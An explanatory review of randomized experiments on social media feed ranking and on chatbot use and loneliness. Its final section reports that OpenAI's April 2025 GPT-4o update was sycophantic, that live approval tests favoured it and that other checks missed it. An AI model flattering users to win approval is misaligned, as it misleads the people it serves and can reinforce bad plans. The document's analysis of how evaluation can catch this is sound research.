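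The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An experiment with about 600 people per group can reliably detect an effect of 0.16 SD. Adjusting for party and other traits lowered that threshold to about 0.12 SD in this study. Several intervals nearly include zero, such as those for the Trump investigations (0.01 to 0.16) and policy priorities (0.02 to 0.20). If the true effect on the attitude index were 0.06 SD, the study would have had less than a 30% chance of detecting it, and any statistically significant estimate would have been too high.

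It also matters whether the researchers planned to divide people by starting feed. The public part of their registration, *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (Hodler 2023), describes one comparison between people on the two feeds and does not mention such a split. Without the split, the estimated effect of the algorithmic feed would have been about 0.02 SD (0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017, the average of the two experiments weighted by size), which is too small for this sample to distinguish from zero.

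The split makes sense because giving people an algorithm and taking it away are different interventions. But Philine Widmer, another member of the team, told PsyPost (2026) that the researchers had not expected the effects to be "so clearly one-directional". An unexpected result from 1,206 people needs replication, preferably in a study that registers the split in advance.

### Experiments that use a product's own settings

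X had no say in the design, timing or analysis. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that when a platform invites researchers in, it may already expect certain results and be preparing to interpret them in its favor. An outside team that uses a public setting avoids this problem and doesn't have to ask permission. The researchers also tested X's own feed, so their results apply to a real product.

Other teams have used similar designs. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared the same two X feeds by controlling which one appeared in participants' browsers for a week at a time. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) had people use different feeds on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, for eight weeks. Participants knew from the instructions that they might or might not notice a change, which should reduce demand effects. People in the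 2023 experiment knew which tab they were on but not the researchers' hypotheses, and it is hard to see why guessing them would have made people less favorable to Ukraine's president in one experiment and not in the other.

Independence made the study smaller and less precise. The researchers had to pay every participant, so their budget determined the sample size. For most participants, they relied on self-reports to learn how closely people had kept to the assigned feed. They also could not tell whether X changed the algorithm during those seven weeks. X has changed it since. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) describes one change from July 2026. The study is evidence about X in 2023, and the effect today could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

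Relying on a setting that X offers its users also limits what researchers can learn. Switching between "Following" and "For you" changes the order of posts, their sources and their political mix at once, so the experiment can't show which change moved people's opinions. It also can't show whether X deliberately favored conservative posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so ranking by engagement could have produced the same tilt. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that such shifts may be a by-product of competition for attention. Users' opinions would have moved either way, but a regulator would need to know the cause to choose a remedy. To isolate one feature of the ranking, researchers have to re-rank the posts themselves.

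### What switching off can measure

Suppose that an algorithm's influence on opinion has a temporary part, which disappears when the algorithm is turned off, and a lasting part. Turning the algorithm on for new users measures both parts together, while turning it off for established users measures only the temporary part. On X, the combined effect was 0.124 SD and the temporary part was close to zero. If both groups of users respond alike, nearly all of the influence was lasting.

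Removing a system therefore measures how much of its effect is reversible within the study period, not how much the system has already changed people. Meta's chronological feed experiment may have produced null results because participants kept the friends and pages they had followed while the algorithm was on, or because the algorithm had never influenced anyone's politics. The X experiment makes the first explanation more credible, but it can't show which is true of Facebook, a different platform with different users.

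Gauthier and colleagues think the same mechanism might explain why deactivation experiments have sometimes found political effects, since someone who deactivates Facebook also stops seeing the accounts they follow there. This explanation fits the fall in polarization in the 2018 deactivation experiment, but it fits the 2020 experiment less well, because most political effects there were close to zero.

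Like Meta's feed experiments, the X experiment can't measure how an algorithm changes what people write. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that this change happens gradually, as people learn from the ranking which messages spread.

The distinction between temporary and lasting effects could matter even more for chatbots. A chatbot might persuade some of its users over several months that they can't trust their doctors. If an auditor then paid half of those users to stop using it for four weeks, the auditor might find no difference in trust between the two groups, because those who stopped would still hold the belief. The auditor would have correctly measured the effect of four weeks without the chatbot, but would have learned almost nothing about the harm it had already done.

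To detect it, the auditor would need to find people who had not yet used the chatbot and randomly assign some of them to start. A stronger design would then take the chatbot away from a random half of the new users and survey everyone again months later. That would show how much of any effect remains and for how long, which the X experiment could not show. Such a study gets harder as a product spreads, because non-users become fewer and less typical. Even in 2023, only a quarter of the X users in the experiment were not already on the algorithmic feed, and they had chosen not to use it.

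## Re-ranking posts to test what engagement optimization does

To measure the effect of one kind of post, researchers have to change how much of it people see and leave the rest of the feed alone. Switching people between X's two feeds does not do this. Researchers can make such a change without a platform's permission if volunteers install a browser extension, a small program that can alter a web page before it appears on the screen.

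### How an extension changes a feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used this method on X in the summer of 2024. An earlier version of their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the procedure. Each time a participant loaded the "For you" tab, X sent a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepted the batch and passed it to the researchers' server, where a small, fast language model picked out the political posts. A larger model, GPT-3.5, then checked each one for eight features, such as animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features ("hostile posts" below).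 The server rearranged the batch and returned it to the browser.

The server calculated how many places to lower a hostile post by multiplying its position by its number of features and then by ten. A post in third place with five features would drop 150 places, though a participant who kept scrolling could still reach it. Adding hostile posts was harder because the researchers didn't have access to all of X's posts, so they took hostile posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning.

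All this added about three seconds when the feed first loaded. The server also scored the control group's posts but returned them in their original order, so both groups had the same delay.

### A week with more or less hostility

The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. In one experiment, which 727 people completed, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed. In a separate one, which 529 completed, it added hostile posts. Each experiment had its own control group and started with three days of normal use, then altered the feeds for seven days. Moving hostile posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91%, and adding them raised exposure by 23%.

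The day after the experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt toward people in the other party. They also answered short questions that the extension had placed among the posts. The table gives the effects in points on these scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
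| Warmth toward the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The intervals for both effects on next-day warmth nearly include zero. But the two experiments involved different people, and the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The difference between the two effects is 4.59 points, with an interval from about 1.6 to 7.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

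The sizes of the effects are less certain. Moving down an average of 85 hostile posts a day had about as large an effect as adding 11. The added posts may have been more influential, since the researchers drew them from the 100 highest-scoring ones available. Alternatively, the true effects may differ in size by more than these samples could show.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift in warmth was comparable to three years of average change in the United States. The comparison helps convey the size of the shift, but the historical change has lasted, and nobody checked whether the shift in participants' feelings lasted more than a day. The effects on anger and sadness seem to have been brief, since the groups did not differ significantly in the emotions they reported for the past week in the final survey.

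Demand effects are less of a concern here than in deactivation experiments, where participants know what has changed. About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed changes that the researchers had not made.

Meta's 2020 experiments had found no effect on polarization, even though the one on like-minded sources could have detected a very small change in feelings about the parties. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that changing the amount of animosity people see has a measurable effect, while changing the political slant often does little. This fits the like-minded experiment, which moved posts down because of who wrote them, regardless of hostility. It fits the chronological feed experiment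 less well, because that feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, though it also changed other things.

A longer trial found a small effect in the same direction. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. The methods mostly promoted or added constructive posts and news. On average, they reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by 1.5 points. The trial had ten main outcomes and only 3,739 responses to the final survey, so this result would be weak evidence alone. It is more convincing alongside the earlier result on X.

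One of the five methods promoted constructive posts, and another also demoted insults and outrage. Only the second significantly reduced polarization (by 0.042 SD), but the two did not differ significantly. Even with thousands of participants, the results don't show whether the reduction came from promoting constructive posts or from demoting insults and outrage.

### What engagement ranking selects

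To find out whether ranking by engagement promotes hostile posts, researchers have to compare the posts it selects for a user with those another rule would have selected for the same user. Evidence that hostile posts can affect the people who see them does not answer this question.

Smitha Milli and colleagues made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They used an extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

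The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24 SD) than the chronological ones. Readers also felt angrier (0.27 SD) and worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) after reading them. Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD.

The engagement ranking's tweets made users slightly happier as well as angrier. Asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, users rated the ranking's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so it increased use while giving people less of what they said they wanted in political content.

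The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also showed people fewer tweets from the other side, and it did not significantly change how they felt about either side. Ranking by stated preference could make a feed more pleasant but more one-sided.

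The researchers avoided this by choosing the less hostile tweets when several tied on stated preference. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The test was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. A platform could choose from thousands, including civil posts by opponents that users might welcome.

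Some forms of engagement reflect people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI described. The researchers measured how well the values expressed in posts that people liked, reposted or replied to matched those people's stated values, on a scale from −1 to 1. The match was 0.25 for Democrats' likes, 0.41 for their reposts and −0.07 for their replies. For Republicans, the figures were 0.22, 0.28 and 0.06. A ranking algorithm that weights replies heavily may therefore rely most on the form of engagement that least reflects users' values. But the figures come from only 149 people who liked, reposted or replied to anything the researchers could score, and the researchers did not randomly vary the weight on replies.

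### Do toxic posts increase engagement?

If toxic posts keep people on a platform, an algorithm that maximizes engagement will tend to promote them, whatever its developers intend. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic posts do keep people on a platform by hiding them from some of their 742 participants for six weeks. Their browser extension hid any text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that a classifier predicted more than three in ten people would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that those participants would otherwise have seen.

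Hiding toxic posts lowered an index of engagement by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, people spent 1.3 fewer minutes per day (a 9% drop) and saw 27% fewer ads. They also spent 1.8 more minutes per day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, so a platform that hides toxic posts may lose users' time to its rivals.

Hiding any 7% of a feed might make it less engaging. A second control group with the same number of harmless posts hidden would have tested this directly. Instead, the researchers ran a survey experiment in which 4,120 people saw either more toxic or less toxic posts. Those who saw the more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, which suggests that toxicity itself attracts clicks.

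The survey also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts later. There was tentative evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than a neutral one. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount, and people found a profane post more entertaining than a milder version. So a person may click on a hateful post out of curiosity and still prefer not to have seen it.

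Other experiments had mixed results on whether platforms lose engagement when feeds are altered. The 2024 version of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant effects on time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. In the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook but 0.32 minutes more on X, so X's own ranking was not maximizing time spent, at least for these users. The altered feeds also lowered users' ratings of their experience on the platforms by 0.038 SD, mainly under two methods that replaced or added posts.

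### Replacing personal taste with chance

An extension can reorder, hide or add posts in a volunteer's browser, but it can't change the platform's own algorithm. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested changing that algorithm, in partnership with an Indian platform similar to TikTok that the paper calls TipTop. TipTop's algorithm represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and uses the list to choose posts that will keep that user watching. In February 2023, the platform replaced the list with random numbers for two million users, so that their feeds no longer depended on their tastes. Six million others served as controls.

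Kalra analyzed 231,814 of these people, all active users of the Hindi version. They had agreed to experiments in the platform's terms of service but did not know about this one. This is a weak form of consent, but it largely avoids demand effects and unusual volunteers.

In the first month, treated users spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer toxic posts, partly because they saw fewer posts overall. Control users viewed about 247 posts in a month, 19 of them toxic (7.7%). Treated users viewed about 212, and the 27% drop implies that about 14 were toxic (6.5%). For the average user, personalization raised the toxic share only a little, but it also increased exposure to toxic posts by keeping people on the platform longer.

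The average combines two opposite effects. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, the control group saw 38 toxic posts in a month and the treated group saw 49% fewer. Among those who had previously seen the fewest, the control group saw 10 and the treated group saw 13. Ranking by engagement had shown toxic posts to people who engaged with them and had shown fewer to everyone else. An auditor who looked only at the average would miss both the most exposed users and those a random feed would make worse off.

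Treated users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post if they saw one. Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes drive much of their behavior and that they seek out what the algorithm no longer supplies. But as with X's feed, some of what looks like fixed taste may be a lasting effect of earlier months with the algorithm. Political attitudes did not differ between the groups, though the surveys could rule out only changes of about five percentage points or more.

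### Connecting harm to the optimized quantity

To attribute a harm to engagement optimization rather than just to the product, researchers need evidence that ranking by engagement selects more of some content than a realistic alternative would, that this content increases engagement, and that seeing it harms people. A deactivation experiment doesn't test any of these claims separately.

For hostile political posts, there is now some evidence for each claim. Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking selected more hostility than a chronological feed did, and Kalra found that personalization increased average exposure to toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced engagement. Piccardi and colleagues showed in experiments that hostile posts made people colder toward the other party.

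But these findings come from different platforms and years and concern different kinds of content. For example, a rude comment under a video may not be political, and a polite post can support undemocratic practices. In the X experiment, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. X's ranking might therefore spread partisan hostility mainly because it promotes politics in general. If so, reducing the weight on angry replies would help less than one might expect.

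Randomly assigning people to feeds that maximize different quantities would be a more direct test. In the Bluesky trial mentioned earlier, researchers built an engagement-based feed modeled on those of the big platforms (Northwestern University, 2026). They compared it with a chronological feed and with one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters. This last feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform. Because the researchers wrote the ranking rules, they knew what each feed was designed to promote, which outsiders can only infer for X or Facebook.

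### Phones, definitions and other people's posts

The extensions in these studies worked only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. On one of the two recruitment sites for the X experiment, 4,293 people started the screening, and 1,753 of them installed the extension and opened X. Even the heavy desktop users in the study of toxic posts said they spent about 40% of their Twitter and Facebook time on other devices, where the extension did not change their feeds. This would make the measured effects smaller than those of changing every feed a person sees.

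Researchers also have to decide which posts count as bad. One of the eight features in the X experiment was opposition to bipartisan cooperation, which some people would call a legitimate political position. The classifier flagged 34% of political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% in Democrats' feeds, so a platform that adopted it would probably face accusations of bias. Checking a classifier against human readers shows whether it detects the intended features, but not whether those features are harmful. Asking users what they want to see partly avoids this problem, though people may want to see attacks on their opponents.

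Most of these experiments were also short. As with Meta's, none changed the feeds of everyone a participant knew. In the study that hid toxic content, participants' own posts and comments became about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. If that happened across a whole platform, each person would also see less hostility from others, and the total effect could be larger than any of these experiments measured. Creators might also find new ways to attract attention under the new ranking. Measuring either response would require changing the feeds of whole communities, including the people who write most of the posts.

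## Trials that assign people to use chatbots

In most early trials of chatbots' effects on loneliness, researchers changed how people used the chatbot without changing the model. They asked people to talk to a chatbot every day, then compared them with people who used it differently or did something else. When the comparison group carries on as usual, the trial is a deactivation experiment in reverse. Both designs measure the effect of the whole product, but assigning people to use a chatbot can also detect lasting changes in new users.

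Technology executives have promoted chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that most people want more social connection and that chatbots could help (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). Some trials have found that chatbots reduce loneliness, others have found no clear effect, and the largest found that chatbots increase it.

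### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). People talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day.

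These assignments had little or no effect on how lonely people felt or how much they socialized. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness compared with text among people who used ChatGPT little or moderately, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice.

The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. Each type of conversation had about 327 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 SD between two types, which is more than three times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020. Adjusting for people's earlier answers could make smaller differences detectable.

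Fang and colleagues also adjusted these comparisons for the time people spent with ChatGPT. This adjustment could hide part of an effect. Suppose an engaging voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them lonelier. The voice will look harmless if researchers compare only people who talked for equally long. The adjustment also weakens the random assignment, because people who talk to a dull voice for ten minutes may differ from people who talk to an engaging one for the same time. The finding that voice helps light users but not heavy ones has the same weakness, since people chose how much to talk.

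A later analysis of the same trial, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer difference. The researchers had asked people at the start and end of the trial whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Preference for a human fell by 10.3% among people assigned to personal conversations and by 5.4% among those assigned to open-ended ones. It barely changed in the non-personal group.

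Shi and colleagues conclude that ordinary use is enough to draw people away from human support. But only the open-ended group used ChatGPT in a way close to ordinary use, and its shift toward AI was smaller than the personal group's. The question also measured whom people said they would prefer, not whom they turned to. Someone who has learned that a chatbot can be useful late at night may answer differently and still call a friend the next day.

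### Heavy users were lonelier

The result that drew the most attention was that, in all nine groups, people who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier, socialize less and depend more on the chatbot emotionally. This is a correlation, even though the trial was randomized, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not how many minutes people spent. Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the lead researchers, told AI Frontiers for *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* that it remained an open question whether loneliness increases use or use increases loneliness.

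Other studies suggest that loneliness does lead some people to chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with less social support were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, although the size of their social network did not predict how intensively they used it overall. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Whether loneliness or chatbot use seemed to come first depended on which of two reasonable measures of loneliness they used. On a single question about emotional isolation, a rise in chatbot use predicted a rise in loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

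Researchers could test whether longer use causes loneliness by assigning some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty. They would also need a group without a chatbot to measure the effect of using one at all. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their trial had no such group. If five minutes a day with ChatGPT had made everyone 0.1 SD lonelier, whatever the voice or topic, all nine groups would have changed by the same amount, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect.

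### Twelve thousand French adults

A much larger trial in early 2026 did include people who carried on as usual. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. This half could use any chatbot and talk for as long as they liked. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov.

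*Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) set out two opposing sets of predictions. Talking to an AI might help people make sense of their feelings and become more confident with others, or it might keep their minds on their problems and replace time with friends. The results fit the pessimistic predictions. People asked to talk to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time with friends and family.

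The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.06 SD. With the sample they recruited, a difference of about 0.04 SD could be statistically significant. The consistent direction is therefore good evidence that the request to talk to an AI had some harmful effect on average, but not that the harm was large.

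Despite this, the treatment group rated their conversations as pleasant, and more so than the control group rated theirs. But only people who had talked to an AI about personal matters could answer that question, so the difference may partly reflect who answered. A company that tuned its chatbot to such ratings would have considered the result a success. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a conversation might sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong rumination, leaving someone a little less inclined to go out or call a friend. The trial did not test this explanation.

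The trial also didn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily reflection. According to the instructions in the *Questionnaire*, the treatment group was to talk to the AI about things such as their day, feelings, goals and worries. No group spent the same time writing about those things in a diary, so some of the harm might have come from dwelling on them every day. Both groups kept a daily record of whether they had discussed personal matters with an AI, so record-keeping alone can't explain the difference between them.

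Demand effects are also possible, because participants knew the study was about AI and reported their own loneliness. Someone who thought it unhealthy to confide in a machine might have given gloomier answers after a month of doing so. But the instructions did not hint at a particular result, and such a belief seems less likely to change someone's count of dinners eaten alone.

### Being told to talk

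The main estimate in the French trial is an intention-to-treat effect, which is smaller than the effect of the conversations themselves because some people in the treatment group ignored the request and some in the control group were already confiding in chatbots.

Suppose that 10 in every 100 people would talk to an AI about their lives every day without being asked, 50 would do so only if asked, and 40 would not do so even if asked. If the treatment group ends up 0.05 SD lonelier on average than the control group, the conversations made the 50 who started 0.10 SD lonelier on average (0.05 / 0.5), assuming that the request did not affect anyone else. Worries about AI companionship are mostly about the 10 who would talk to an AI anyway, but the trial can't measure the effect on them because they do so in both groups.

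People who choose to confide in a chatbot may respond differently from the French participants, who were asked to talk even on days when they had nothing to say. Voluntary users can wait until they have something to discuss and stop if it makes them feel worse. This difference alone would make the trial exaggerate the harm to them. But voluntary users may also be more vulnerable. Crédoc, a French research center, found that people who use AI for emotional support or companionship have more active social lives than average but still feel lonely. Voluntary users might also talk for much longer than the brief daily conversation the researchers requested.

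The French participants enjoyed their conversations while their lives got slightly worse on other measures. This does give some reason to worry about people who choose to use chatbots. If they judge a chatbot by how pleasant the conversations are, they may not notice if it makes them lonelier, so voluntary use is weak evidence of benefit. Finding out whether it actually harms them would require an experiment on people who already confide in chatbots.

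### A stranger, a journal or a friendly bot

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a smaller trial at the university. Researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another new student, chatting with a bot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. They designed Sam to listen, validate students' feelings and check in on them like an ideal friend.

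After two weeks, only the students who texted another person had become less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media. The chatbot, Sam, did no better than the journal. But students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, so Sam seems to have offered some relief.

Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they wrote to Sam or to another student. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to offer support when they were talking to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead researcher, thinks the chance to care for someone else may be what the chatbot lacked. According to a summary by Lila Metko, the human pairs also met in person at the start, so a simpler possibility is that they benefited from knowing another student on campus, not just from the texting.

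With about 99 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.40 SD or more. It therefore can't rule out that Sam reduced loneliness somewhat, or increased it by as much as the French trial might have found. The researchers caution that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. They also point out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might help someone more isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

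*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a similar result. It compared three weeks of using a companion chatbot with three weeks of playing word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or people's social lives.

### The case that companions help

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reached the opposite conclusion from the French trial. In one experiment, they measured people's loneliness before and after a single session. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People had underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

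The team then followed people for a week and found that the companion kept reducing loneliness. De Freitas wrote in To Vima that about 1,100 people took part and that their loneliness fell by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, the researchers compared a caring chatbot with an assistant that showed no empathy and a bot that could do only simple tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

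People who rate their loneliness just before and after talking to a friendly bot can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues partly addressed this with another experiment that asked about loneliness only afterward, and the benefit remained. But a single question after a conversation mostly measures how the person feels at that moment. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the long-term effects are unknown.

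### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one session | One session | Another person, YouTube or doing nothing | Fell about as much as with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues, longer study | 1 week | A control group | Fell |
| UBC | 2 weeks | A stranger or a journal | Fell only with the stranger |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant effect |
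| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Rose |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Slightly higher with personal topics |

The trials in the table differ in their participants, their chatbots and what the comparison group did, as well as in length, so they don't establish that chatbots help for a week, do nothing for the next two and cause harm by the fourth. The French researchers surveyed people only at the start and end, so nobody knows whether their participants felt less lonely after the first week.

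The choice of measure probably matters more than the number of weeks. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt around the time of a conversation, whereas one of the French questions covered the past two weeks. A chatbot could improve the first and worsen the second. The Canadian trial offers some direct evidence that immediate and longer-term effects can differ, since the same students felt better after talking to Sam but were no less lonely at the end. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) also found an immediate benefit from talking to a chatbot compared with reflecting alone.

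The comparison group also matters. In a single session, talking to a chatbot replaces a few minutes of watching videos or doing nothing. At home, it might replace a phone call, and a person who makes fewer calls may eventually get fewer invitations. The one-session experiment could not have measured that loss, however many people took part, but the French trial could, because its control group went on living as usual. A chatbot can therefore help someone who has no one to call but harm someone who would otherwise have called a friend.

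The French trial is the best guide to what would happen if many adults started confiding in chatbots every day, because it was by far the largest and compared people assigned to use chatbots with people living normally. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues are better evidence of how a conversation affects someone who feels lonely at the time. A trial that recorded people's mood after each conversation and their social lives over several months could test whether the relief and the harm occur in the same people.

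### Taking AI away

Experiments that take chatbots away can study people who chose to use them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports one from summer 2026 with 625 American ChatGPT users. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses for two weeks in the treatment group and one day in the control group. The researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

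The people who went without AI for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely than the controls (95% interval about 0.01 to 0.19, implied by the published p-value). They also saw more people in person (0.18 SD). They did not spend significantly more time working, and their emotional state did not change significantly. The results for loneliness and in-person contact fit the French trial, in which more AI use led to more loneliness and less time with others, but the people who gave up AI in this trial had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks and rarely for company. Some said they had started asking relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked the chatbot, such as recipes and ideas for work.

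People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more. This is another reason to doubt that the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial was mainly causal. The two trials measured different things, though, and people in the deactivation study estimated their own daily use.

The result is fragile. The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found. They also planned to compare the groups' answers at the end of the two weeks, but their main analysis used all the surveys taken during the trial. They say the planned kind of comparison gave a similar estimate. In the treatment group, 14% of people failed to complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the controls, perhaps because the treatment group could earn an $80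 bonus for staying off AI and the controls only $5.71. This uneven attrition could account for some of the difference in loneliness.

Two weeks after the break, the treated group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD, and reported using AI less. ChatGPT account data from the participants who shared it showed no significant difference in use. The benefit could last, since someone who has got back in touch with a friend may stay in touch. But only 442 of the original 625 people answered the two-week survey, so this evidence is weaker than the result during the break.

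A second abstinence study, the University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, has closed recruitment but has not posted results. Over about two weeks, participants go from normal use to a block they can bypass, then to a full block, and then back to normal use. They take thinking tests at repeated lab visits, so if everyone follows that order, the researchers will have to separate the effect of the block from the effect of practice. The study focuses on thinking, productivity, stress and daily habits, so it may detect drawbacks of losing a chatbot that a survey about loneliness would miss.

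## Trials that change how a chatbot behaves

Most of the trials in the previous section changed how much people used a chatbot or what they talked about. To find out whether a behavior such as flattery harms users, researchers have to give people versions of a chatbot that differ only in that behavior. Companies run similar comparisons before they release an update. OpenAI ran one before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The results favored that version, and OpenAI withdrew it days after the release.

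### What OpenAI's live tests missed

OpenAI's live tests measured users' approval and patterns of use. Users liked the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, according to employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). But neither measure could show whether the chatbot gave worse advice, made people surer of bad plans or affected their lives outside the chat.

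OpenAI's other checks did not catch the sycophancy. Results from automated tests of the model's skills and behavior looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI had also tested the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. It now thinks the combination of these changes may have caused the sycophancy.

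Accounts differ on whether staff had recognized the problem. OpenAI says the testers who had doubts about the model had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

The live test's comparison was also limited. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic. A company that compares each update only with the version it would replace can't detect a flaw that both versions share. If every update is slightly more flattering than the last, each test will show a small gain in approval, but none will measure the total change, which a holdout group kept on a much older version would reveal.

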